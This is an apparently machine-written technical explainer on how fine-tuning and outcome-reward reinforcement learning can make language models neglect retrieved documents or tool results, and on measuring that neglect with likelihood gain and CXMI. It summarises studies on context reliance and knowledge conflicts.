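# Detecting when fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore its evidence inputs

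## What it means for a model to ignore its evidence

Language models draw their answers from their input and from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store many facts. An evidence input is material that developers add to the input to inform the answer, often a retrieved document, the result of a tool call, a stored memory, or an image. A model's prior knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what it can answer from its weights and the question alone. Developers commonly fine-tune models (train them further on examples of a task) to answer from the evidence, but sometimes the resulting model answers correctly while making little use of it. Evidence neglect means giving an answer that does not change when evidence relevant to the answer changes. Accuracy scores do not reveal evidence neglect, so finding it requires tests that remove or alter the evidence, compare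 versions of the model, or repeat the training.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a fine-tuned model whom the US fought in World War I and supplied a passage about the declaration of war on Germany. The model answered "Germany", and it gave the same answer after they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage. If a current assistant had the same habit and also cited the passage, a user with the unedited passage would see a correct answer and a source that supports it. An assistant that had used the passage would produce the same output.

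That study used T5, a Google text generator. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, the model still gave the original answer in up to 20% of the altered cases. After fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, the figure reached 75%. Both figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

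"Germany" is the true answer, so sticking to it is reasonable when the passage is doctored history. But people often supply a document because it is newer or more specific than anything in the model's weights, such as a revised price list or a patient's latest test result. A model that habitually ignores documents will quote last year's price. Neglect is therefore defined by how the answer depends on the input, and a model that neglects its documents can still get a perfect test score as long as they agree with what it already knew.

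A knowledge conflict occurs when the evidence and the model's prior knowledge support different answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for contradictions between documents, and for a model that answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Evidence neglect concerns only conflicts between evidence and prior knowledge. Nobody can say in advance which of the two a model will follow, so a developer has to test the model at hand. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some studies in which models rely too heavily on prior knowledge and others in which they mostly follow the documents. In another study it cites, models readily accepted a coherent document presented alone, but favoured their prior knowledge when they saw evidence both for and against it.

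### Likelihood and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it, gives the answer's likelihood. If a model puts 0.5 on "New" and then 0.8 on "York", the likelihood of "New York" is 0.4. For long answers the product becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

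$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $a_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this for any answer, including one the model would never print, so likelihood can reveal effects of the evidence that don't change the printed answer. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports an experiment in which the retrieved text gave Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879, and the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two years. A model might still print 1879 even though the false text had brought the probability of 1889 much closer to that of 1879.

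Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare a model's distribution over answers with and without a given context, and their score is zero when the two distributions are the same. They expected a sentence about Harry hugging Voldemort to have little effect on a model that had already learned the two are enemies, and the same sentence about Susie and Alia to have a large effect. In a model they studied closely, context did change the answers less for familiar entities. A single model's dependence on evidence therefore varies from question to question, and a test built only on famous facts will make the model seem to ignore evidence more widely than it does.

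Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input with a target answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. With the World War I passage and the target "Germany", the training loss falls whether the model gets better at finding the answer in the passage or at recalling the fact. Training reliably favours reading over recall only when the example is context-critical, meaning that its target is improbable unless the model reads the evidence.

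### How evidence reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection using the user's question, then gives the model the question and the passages it finds. The model answers without controlling which passages it receives. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with treating the search engine as a tool. Their model writes a query between two markers. The surrounding software detects the markers, runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model continues writing. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches its action limit.

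A model running in such a loop is an agent. At each step it produces reasoning and an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the outcome of the action becomes part of that history. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, point out that an agent can fail because it never found the needed document or because it found the document and still answered wrongly. Only the second failure can be neglect of evidence in the input, and the two can't be told apart from a wrong final answer alone.

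### What an outcome reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or result is correct. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train leading search agents mostly with outcome rewards, which score an answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Search-R1 checks for a match by exact string matching.

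A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and scores each against the others. If four of eight attempts are right, subtracting the mean score (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives each right attempt +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose two of the right attempts found the answer in a retrieved passage, while the other two settled on it from memory and searched only as a formality. All four get +1. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, describe this as reward misalignment, because an agent gets full credit even when its search merely confirms a guess. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) adds that a careful search is also penalized if it ends in a wrong answer.

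Outcome rewards do not necessarily teach models to avoid evidence. When an agent cannot answer a question from memory, it has to find and read something to score, so the reward favours reading. Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 training improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 41% relative to RAG baselines. The problem arises with questions the model could have answered without the evidence, and the number of these in a training set depends on the model as much as on the data.

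### Three claims and the comparisons they need

"The model ignores its evidence" can mean three different things.

1. The model does not use the evidence now. Testing this takes two inputs and one model: hold the weights and the question fixed, change the evidence, and see whether the answer moves. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) has a clear negative case. The same trained weights scored 63.7% on 171 questions with image and text search available and 14.6% with the tools removed. The tools turned 86 wrong answers into right ones and spoiled two. Whatever else is true of that model, it uses what its tools return on that benchmark.
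2. Fine-tuning reduced the model's use of evidence. This takes two checkpoints, meaning saved copies of the weights from different points in training, with the same change of evidence applied to both. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed models through instruction fine-tuning and found that reliance on context first rose and then declined. The pattern appeared on three datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia model families.
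3. Training could be passed without the evidence. This takes two training runs, one normal and one blind, with the evidence stripped from the training inputs. If the blind run does about as well on the training objective, success in training did not depend on reading.

Each can be true without the others. The "Germany" answer shows neglect in the fine-tuned T5, but it alone does not show that fine-tuning caused the neglect, since the model may have known the fact beforehand. Other results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning played a role. Among answers that matched either the original or the substituted entity, 29.5% matched the original on questions from the training set, compared with 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in training. However, the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, and testing the model before fine-tuning would be more direct.

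Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's use of evidence from strong to moderate without making the model neglect it. A training set that a model could pass without seeing the documents may do no harm to a model that already reads its documents well. Training with evidence can even help. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, compared models trained with and without context and found that training with context made models attend more to the supplied text and ground their answers better in it. This result concerns the effect of the training, not whether a model could have passed it without the context.

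One study often contains several comparisons, which are easy to mix up. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports tests on search questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted, so that the correct response was to abstain. Deleting the evidence raised abstention by only 5 to 10 percentage points in every model tested. This comparison between inputs shows how the models behave now, not how training changed them. The study also compares checkpoints, reporting that Search-R1 training cut one model's abstention on such questions from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. Even this drop does not quite establish that training reduced sensitivity to missing evidence, because the model might have become more likely to answer any question. Separating the two explanations also requires each checkpoint's abstention rate with the evidence intact, so that the effect of deleting the evidence can be compared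 before and after training.

### Why the usual indicators settle nothing

Accuracy, the figure usually reported, doesn't show whether a model used its evidence. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names Paris as the capital of France whether the document supports that answer or is irrelevant. Guo and colleagues tried to measure how common this is among search agents, using a language model to help judge where the support for each correct answer came from. They judged 59.4% of correct answers to be driven by evidence for agents trained with an earlier method that rewards progress towards the answer, and 70.2% for agents trained with their own method, which directly rewards dependence on retrieved text. These judgments are rough, but even a sizeable error would still mean that many correct answers came from memory.

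Accuracy also can't settle the claims about training, because a higher score after fine-tuning may come from better reading of the evidence or from better recall. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, scores on standard benchmarks kept rising while reliance on context fell, so a developer watching only the benchmarks would have missed the decline.

A citation is weaker evidence than it seems that a model used the source, because the model can answer from memory and attach a plausible source afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. One can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues found that removing or swapping the document after the model had answered never changed its reply to this question in their main experiments. The reply depended on internal state left over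 from producing the answer, so it was more than a guess made after the fact, but the experiments do not establish that such replies are generally accurate.

A log of tool calls records what a model requested, but not whether it used the results. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows that agents can learn to make needless requests from accidental patterns in their training data. After training with cues that suggested search, agents ran searches on mathematics problems that called for code, and the cue raised the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept querying sources whose results they had themselves judged useless. More searching does not go with better answers either. Of the six agents that Liu and Zhu compared on the same hard questions, the most accurate made a median of 14 searches and got 74.1% right, while the least accurate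 made a median of 33 and got 38.0% right.

The same experiments also show that agents don't always neglect their evidence. Accuracy rose with the share of relevant documents an agent retrieved, and agents that missed the key documents for a question almost never answered it correctly. The questions were too obscure for memory to help much, so the agents depended on what they found.

A developer who suspects that a model ignores its evidence starts by learning how fine-tuning shifts a model between evidence and prior knowledge, since that indicates where to look. The next step is to measure how much the evidence raises an answer's likelihood, and to distinguish neglect of the evidence from cases where the model already knew the answer. Comparing the model with its starting version then helps identify what fine-tuning changed, and blind training, which withholds the evidence, tests whether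 the training required it. Agents that search, use tools or keep memories need adapted versions of these tests. The developer then repairs the training, tests again and judges how much the results can establish.

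## How fine-tuning shifts a model between evidence and prior knowledge

Fine-tuning can make a model follow its evidence more closely or less closely, and a single training run can do one and then the other. The direction seems to depend mainly on how much the evidence helps the model predict the training targets. Training strengthens the model's use of the evidence when the targets are hard to predict without it, but that use can fade when the model could have predicted them anyway. The experiments support this account unevenly. Reinforcement learning complicates it because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries.

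### Reliance on context rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues give the most detailed account of a decline. They fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) using instruction fine-tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with good responses. They trained on three public collections of general-purpose instructions (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two epochs, or passes through the data.

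Every 50 training steps, the researchers tested whether the model followed a context that contradicted its prior knowledge. They built new tests because earlier ones used software to swap names in a passage, and the software missed some mentions of the original answer. One new test uses biographies of 500 real people, written with a similar structure so that a program can change a name or an achievement consistently. Another has 400 questions about fictional events. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves to Herat, and the model must then name the capital of Afghanistan. A test borrowed from an existing benchmark has no document. The model is told to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder".

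During training on TULU, Llama2-7B's reliance on context that contradicted its prior knowledge rose from about 30% to about 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the fictional events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. Meanwhile, the average score on four benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, kept rising. Telling the model to answer only from the input context did not prevent the decline. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but training all the weights gave the same pattern.

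Llama2-7B still ended slightly above where it began. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen a small improvement and missed that the model had gained far more and then lost most of that gain.

### Simpler explanations that failed

Reliance often peaked well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had seen each example at most once, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the decline that followed. Ordinary forgetting doesn't fit either, because it would have made the skill steadily worse, and here the skill improved first.

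Goyal and colleagues tested whether the model relied less on altered passages only because it had learned more facts that competed with them. They removed every Alpaca example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the data, and tested the model on passages with false capitals. The model's reliance on the passages still rose and then fell, so it had shifted towards memory in general, including for facts that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

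The training sets might also have contained too few examples that required reading a context. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples come with an input context, and *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also found context-dependent instructions rare in the three tuning sets it scored. But when Goyal and colleagues trained on only that 30%, reliance on context again rose at first and then fell. It also fell during training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

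So supplying a context with every example is not enough. They argue that the model must also need the context to answer. For example, the context might report that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question might ask what instrument Emmy played. The model has no prior knowledge of Emmy and has to use the context, so the example is context-critical. If the question and context were about Einstein instead, the model could answer from memory.

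Earlier words in the target can also make the context redundant. If the instruction asks for the top five scorers from a country named in the context, the model needs the context for the first player. After that, it can infer the country from the players already listed, because supervised training always supplies the correct earlier words.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea by measuring each target's perplexity without the context. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so text that the model predicts well has low perplexity. They removed the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity and trained on the rest. The decline nearly disappeared on Alpaca and disappeared entirely on SQuAD.

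This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the effect goes away when they change the suspected cause. A run that dropped a random 25% of the examples would have made the evidence stronger, because easily predicted targets may differ from the others in more than redundancy, for instance by being shorter or more formulaic. Filtering also lowered benchmark scores compared with training on all of Alpaca.

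### How the pull reverses during training

Training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and badly predicted examples influence that direction most. With the usual loss, each example pushes up the score of its correct next token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If $p$ is 0.05 for a context-critical example and 0.7 for a redundant one, $1-p$ is 0.95 and 0.3, so the push from the context-critical example is about three times as large. The model improves on that example by drawing more on the context.

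Once that example reaches $p = 0.95$, its gradient on the target logit has shrunk to 0.05 in magnitude, and the redundant example has more influence on the update. If the model predicts the redundant example's target better from memory than from the document, relying more on memory lowers the loss further. This shift raises the loss only slightly on the context-critical examples, which the model already predicts well, but it shows up later when a document contradicts the model's memory.

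Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with a single layer. Its input has three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". In simplified notation, the model's scores for the possible answers are

$$z = \alpha_c v_c + \alpha_s v_s + \alpha_r v_r$$

The weights $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_r$ are the shares of attention that the model gives to the context, the subject and the relation, and they add up to one. Each token contributes a list of scores $v$, with one score for every possible answer. The scores in $v_c$ favour the answer in the context, while those in $v_s$ reflect whatever the model learned about Thailand in pretraining.

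In a context-critical example, $v_s$ carries no useful information, so only more attention to the context helps. In a redundant example, the context and $v_s$ both favour the right answer, and $v_s$ favours it more strongly at the start of fine-tuning. The proof assumes that training changes only the attention weights and that there are at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. Under these and some further assumptions, there is a learning rate at which the first training step moves attention from the subject to the context and the second step moves it back. The model therefore favours Chiang Mai most after the first step when given the conflicting input "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital".

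Adding recall examples with no context to mixed training data further strengthens the push towards the subject. If training can also change the $v$ scores, the model starts to memorize the answers to context-critical examples, which makes their context redundant. Whether an example is context-critical therefore depends on the checkpoint as well as the text, and a dataset may require less reading of the context in the third epoch than in the first.

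Two training steps in a one-layer model differ greatly from fine-tuning Llama. However, Goyal and colleagues did find that Llama's attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. They make no causal claim about this pattern, because in a deep network information from the context spreads to other positions as it passes through the layers.

The theory suggests adding examples where the context contradicts memory, so that relying on memory raises the loss. Goyal and colleagues tried this with partial success. They added question-and-passage pairs with swapped names, at 10% of Alpaca's size. The model then followed altered biographies much more often, but it did no better at finishing famous quotations with the wrong word. Its SQuAD accuracy dropped from 76% to 62%, perhaps because the new data discouraged true answers and SQuAD's answers are true. With TULU, the added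 pairs were only 1% of the data, and the decline continued.

Training only the query and key matrices, the weights that determine where attention goes, helped with the fictional events but not with the biographies or the quotations.

### Training that increases dependence on evidence

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight "documents", each a single sentence that another language model had written to support the correct answer. In some runs, all eight came from the question's own domain. In others, four or all eight came from a different domain, so a law question might come with sentences about health. The number of documents stayed the same, and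 only their relevance changed.

They then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, with documents that pointed to a wrong answer, and with none. The difference between accuracy with supporting and with conflicting documents shows how strongly the answers depend on what the documents say. Averages over the four domains give these differences, in percentage points:

| Qwen3 model | Before fine-tuning | After training with irrelevant documents | After training with relevant documents |
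|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.4 | 22.1 | 64.9 |
| 1.7B | 48.9 | 36.3 | 61.9 |
| 4B | 47.6 | 42.2 | 65.5 |
| 8B | 48.3 | 42.6 | 66.2 |
| 14B | 48.5 | 43.3 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning with relevant documents made every model depend more on its evidence, while fine-tuning with irrelevant documents made every model depend on it less. The decrease was large in the smallest model and modest in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

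Uzunoglu and colleagues call this dependence on context "context addiction" and treat it as a weakness, whereas Goyal and colleagues count it as success. They judge it differently because Goyal and colleagues' tests reward a model for accepting a passage that contradicts its memory, while Uzunoglu and colleagues' tests mark that as wrong. Neither standard suits every application. A support assistant should follow a revised price list, but a medical assistant should not follow a sentence that someone wrote to mislead it.

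Closed-book accuracy, measured without any documents, was also 1.7 to 6.3 points lower after training with relevant documents than after training with irrelevant ones, although the smallest difference, for the 8B model, was not statistically significant. Compared with its untuned version, the 0.6B model lost almost nothing from training with relevant documents, going from 23.4% to 23.2%, but it missed the improvement that training with irrelevant documents brought. The 14B model fell further below its untuned version, from 63.5% to 58.4%.

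Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the weights need not store facts that the input supplies. They prove that the minimum task information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate cannot increase as the context grows, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find weights that store only this minimum.

In a further experiment that gives more direct evidence about the cause, they trained only the attention modules of some models and only the feed-forward layers of others. Attention moves information between positions in the input, and researchers associate feed-forward layers with stored facts. When both groups were trained with the same relevant documents, the attention-only models scored 5.9 to 12.0 points lower on misleading documents than the feed-forward-only models. Goyal and colleagues' partial success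 with query and key matrices is consistent with this result.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 instruction examples, each with a relevant passage, and separately on the same examples without the passages. On eleven sets of questions with the context supplied, training with passages raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. The gain was larger where passages conflicted with common knowledge, and on one such set Llama 3.1 rose from 60.7% to 72.3%. However, Llama 2 lost almost ten points on another set. The models trained with passages did worse when tested without them. The benefit carried over to image-reading models that Lee and colleagues built on top of the text models.

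They also compared the internal activations of each Llama 3.1 version with and without a passage in the input. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 for the version trained without passages, so the passage changed that model's internal state rather little. The average was 0.55 for the version trained with passages.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on which text the training loss covers. Lee and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the response. When they computed it on the passage too, Llama 3.1's accuracy on the conflict questions fell from 72.3% to 47.0%, well below the 60.7% it reached after training without passages. They suggest that the model then has to store the passages in its weights to reduce the loss. Two developers could fine-tune on identical documents and get opposite results because of a loss setting that neither reported.

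A related problem appears when developers train a model to remember the contents of a text. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), fine-tuned models answered questions about facts late in the text much less accurately than questions about early ones. The drop was steeper in larger models, and more training steps did not reduce it. These results are consistent with a model learning a late fact partly as a continuation of the sentences before it, which are missing when a user asks the question on its own.

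### Whether redundancy reconciles the results

These results disagree partly because they rest on different comparisons. Goyal and colleagues report a fall from a peak in the middle of training. The Qwen3 figures are for the start and end of training, and Lee and colleagues compare two finished models. A model's reliance on context could rise from 30% to 60%, fall back to 35%, and still be higher than it was at the start or than in a version trained without context.

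A lack of external knowledge in the training data, the alternative explanation Lee and colleagues offer, cannot fully explain the loss of context awareness that studies have reported. In Goyal and colleagues' runs on SQuAD and on the context-only part of Alpaca, every example had a context, and reliance on context still declined.

Redundancy is a better candidate, and the Qwen3 results allow a rough test of it. Before fine-tuning, the models knew least about law. Without documents, they answered 15% to 38% of law questions correctly, depending on model size, compared with 21% to 74% in the other domains. If redundancy weakens the push towards evidence, training with relevant documents should have increased dependence most in law, and it did at every model size. The difference between supporting and conflicting accuracy widened by 18.5 to 34.9 points in law and by 4.2 to 19.1 points elsewhere.

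Uzunoglu and colleagues do not draw this inference from the figures. Law and health questions differ in many ways, and the generated sentences may have revealed more of the answer in law.

The same figures count against the stronger claim that evidence about familiar subjects always pushes a model back to memory. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model answered 73% of the health questions without documents, yet training with relevant documents still made it more dependent on them. One possible reason is that the documents still helped with many questions, since the model scored 95% with supporting documents. In Goyal and colleagues' proof, the pull towards memory comes from examples where memory predicts the answer better than the context does, and there may have been few of those.

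Lee and colleagues trained some models on passages that agreed with the model's prior knowledge and others on passages rewritten to contradict it. Both groups answered better from passages than models trained without them, even when the test passages were counterfactual. So evidence that agrees with what a model knows can still teach it to use passages, at least compared with no evidence. The experiment was not designed to test whether such evidence teaches this as much as context-critical evidence does.

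Evidence can also fail to help because it is irrelevant. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu et al., 2026) studied models that see a few solved examples before each new problem, mostly on translation tasks. The solved examples serve as the evidence. When the researchers chose them at random during training, the models steadily lost the ability to use a closely related example. By the end of training, these models often did worse when given a related example than models trained without examples. When training always supplied similar examples, the models kept using them but learned less of the task itself.

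To test whether the models were reading the examples or just copying from them, Malu and colleagues also shuffled the translations so that none belonged to the sentence beside it. Models trained on similar examples were more likely to reproduce one of the translations regardless of which sentence it accompanied. Strong dependence on context can therefore include much indiscriminate copying. Mixing related and unrelated examples, within individual inputs and across the training set, largely avoided both problems.

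Neither irrelevant nor redundant evidence does much to improve the model's prediction of the target. Training may favour whichever source makes the prediction easier. Uzunoglu and colleagues found hints of this in tiny models they trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Adding more solved examples to the input made the models depend on those examples in operations on bits and strings, but hardly at all in digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. The gradients also shrank as examples were added, but only in the bit and string tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the examples offered an easier way to predict the answer.

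This account fits most of the results, but none of the studies varied relevance and redundancy separately in the same models. It is useful for choosing which training examples to inspect, but it can't yet predict what a particular fine-tuning run will do.

### Reinforcement learning with a known right answer

In reinforcement learning, the evidence in an agent's history is often ambiguous, so it isn't obvious how much the agent should change its behaviour in response. If a command fails once, the cause may be a new software version or a temporary fault. The supervised experiments mostly avoid this difficulty.

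In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by building a world in which they could calculate the answer. The agent plays short text puzzles in which a locked chest blocks the exit and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a small share of games the rule has changed, and the hammer works but the key never does. A failed attempt looks the same whether or not the rule has changed.

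Let $\nu$ be the share of games in which the rule has changed. After $k$ failures with the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this is one of them:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

If the rule changes in 5% of games, the probability $\pi$ that it has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last permitted attempt, the key wins with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ passes about 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

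The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games generated by a scripted player, which switched to the hammer after each failure with exactly the Bayesian probability. The models put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two, close to the ideal 21% and 57%.

Training with an outcome reward then lowered the probability on the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure, and raised it from 56% to 77% after two. For rules that change in 30% of games, a single failure is enough to justify switching, and the probability after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. The reward depends on winning, not on accurate beliefs, so the models moved away from the Bayesian probabilities and towards the better action. On new problems, they closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their original reward and the best achievable one.

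The drop from 22% to 10% is an improvement, because one failure is a poor reason to give up on the key. But a test for evidence neglect that measured the model only after one failure would make it look less responsive to evidence than it was before training. A decline in responsiveness is a sign of harm only where the evidence was strong enough to change the best answer.

### When the model rarely follows the evidence

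Training did not teach models to switch in time when they had very rarely seen a player do so. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted players with one that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the games showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model rarely tried the hammer when it would have worked, and it kept receiving rewards for using the key.

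Near the boundary, a run usually learned to switch tools on all nine test rules or on none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. The models seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the agent never tried the other tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

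What separated the runs was how often training could reward a switch. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are zero and the group has no effect. A group on a changed chest pushes the model towards the hammer only if at least one attempt switches in time and wins. The number of such groups to expect over a run is

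$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ succeeds by switching, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ is the number of times the run presents each problem. The researchers calculated all of this from the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. When $D$ was about 35, half of the runs learned to switch. At about 10 it was one in ten, and at about 80 it was nine in ten.

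Counting groups also explains why large groups did worse on the same budget. Suppose each attempt at a changed chest has a 3% chance of succeeding by switching. A budget of 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 covers 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed chest. Each of those groups has an 11% chance of containing a success, so about 147 would contain one. In groups of 256, the same budget covers only 400 problems and about 20 changed chests, so at most about 20 groups could contain a success. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised that 1 run to all 10.

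More attempts also helped. For the switch that no run had learned, the researchers gave 20 new runs four or eight times as many attempts. Based on the count, they expected 15.1 of these runs to succeed, and 15 did. The earlier runs had failed because they were too short, not because RL could not teach the switch.

Search agents may face the same obstacle, though that is an extrapolation. If a model's memory is right about most training questions, few groups of attempts will include one that succeeds by relying on a document over memory. Training would then strengthen the habit of answering from memory, even though the reward never penalizes reading. A developer could estimate how many such successes to expect by testing the starting model on questions its memory gets wrong.

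The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe; lowering the learning rate alone raised the requirement two- to threefold. Across 910 runs with thirteen recipes, the number of groups always predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. But the fitted formula failed for learning rates lower than those it was fitted on and for new model sizes. All the models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and had no knowledge beyond the puzzles. The evidence was always the agent's own failures rather than a document.

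A brief trial with OLMo-3-7B, an openly released language model, gave partly similar results. Its final version switched tools after one failure 95% of the time when its prior belief in the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time when that belief was strong. It also switched more readily than the version before post-training. But it won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so the researchers could not run reinforcement learning on it. Whether the count works for a model with real prior knowledge is still unknown.

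## Measuring how much the evidence raises the answer's likelihood

Evidence can change the probability a model assigns to an answer without changing the model's output. A developer with access to these probabilities can measure the change by scoring the same answer with and without the evidence in the input.

### The likelihood gain

The likelihood gain is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

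$$G(a; e \mid q) = \log p(a \mid q, e) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $e$ the evidence and $a$ the answer. A document that raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a gain of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A gain of zero means the evidence didn't change the answer's probability, and a negative gain means it made the answer less likely, as a misleading document might do to the right answer. Because no probability exceeds 1, the gain can't exceed $-\log p(a \mid q)$. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 without the evidence, the gain can be at most 0.105 nats.

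Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, use this measure for question answering and also subtract one document's gain from another's. The term without evidence then cancels:

$$G(a; e_1 \mid q) - G(a; e_2 \mid q) = \log p(a \mid q, e_1) - \log p(a \mid q, e_2)$$

Developers don't need to run the model on the question alone if they only want to know whether the right document raises the answer's likelihood more than another document does.

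The gain also estimates a standard quantity from information theory, pointwise conditional mutual information. This compares how often a particular answer and a particular piece of evidence occur together, given the question, with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(a; e \mid q) = \log \frac{p(a, e \mid q)}{p(a \mid q)\, p(e \mid q)} = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

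The second step uses $p(a, e \mid q) = p(a \mid q, e)\, p(e \mid q)$, and the result is the likelihood gain.

The two match exactly only if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution. In such a distribution, $p(a \mid q)$ is the average of $p(a \mid q, e)$ over all the evidence that might have accompanied the question. A language model given only the question instead predicts what usually follows a question with no document attached, which may be quite different from that average. The gain also reflects the model's own probabilities, whether or not they are sensible. If a model relies on a forged document, the forged answer will have a large gain.

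### The average over a dataset

In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) studied whether translation systems use the sentences before the current one. In one of their examples, the English text describes the Church as merciful and continues, "It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German translation of "it" should be "sie", because the German word for church is feminine, but only the earlier sentence shows that "it" refers to the Church. A system that can read the earlier sentence may still ignore it and write "es".

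They call their measure conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). It starts from cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to real data. Let $X$ be the sentence to translate, $C$ its context and $Y$ the correct translation. Subtracting the cross-entropy with context from the cross-entropy without it gives

$$\text{CXMI} = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i$$

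CXMI is the average likelihood gain over a test set. It is called "cross" because the data come from the world and the log-probabilities come from a model. If the model's probabilities matched the true ones, CXMI would equal the true conditional mutual information, which is never negative. With a real model, it can fall below zero when the context hurts the model's predictions more than it helps them.

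The average gain doesn't show how much gains differ between questions. It is 0.3 nats whether each of 100 questions gains 0.3 nats or 10 questions gain 3 nats and the other 90 gain nothing. A developer investigating neglect should keep the individual gains and look at how they are spread.

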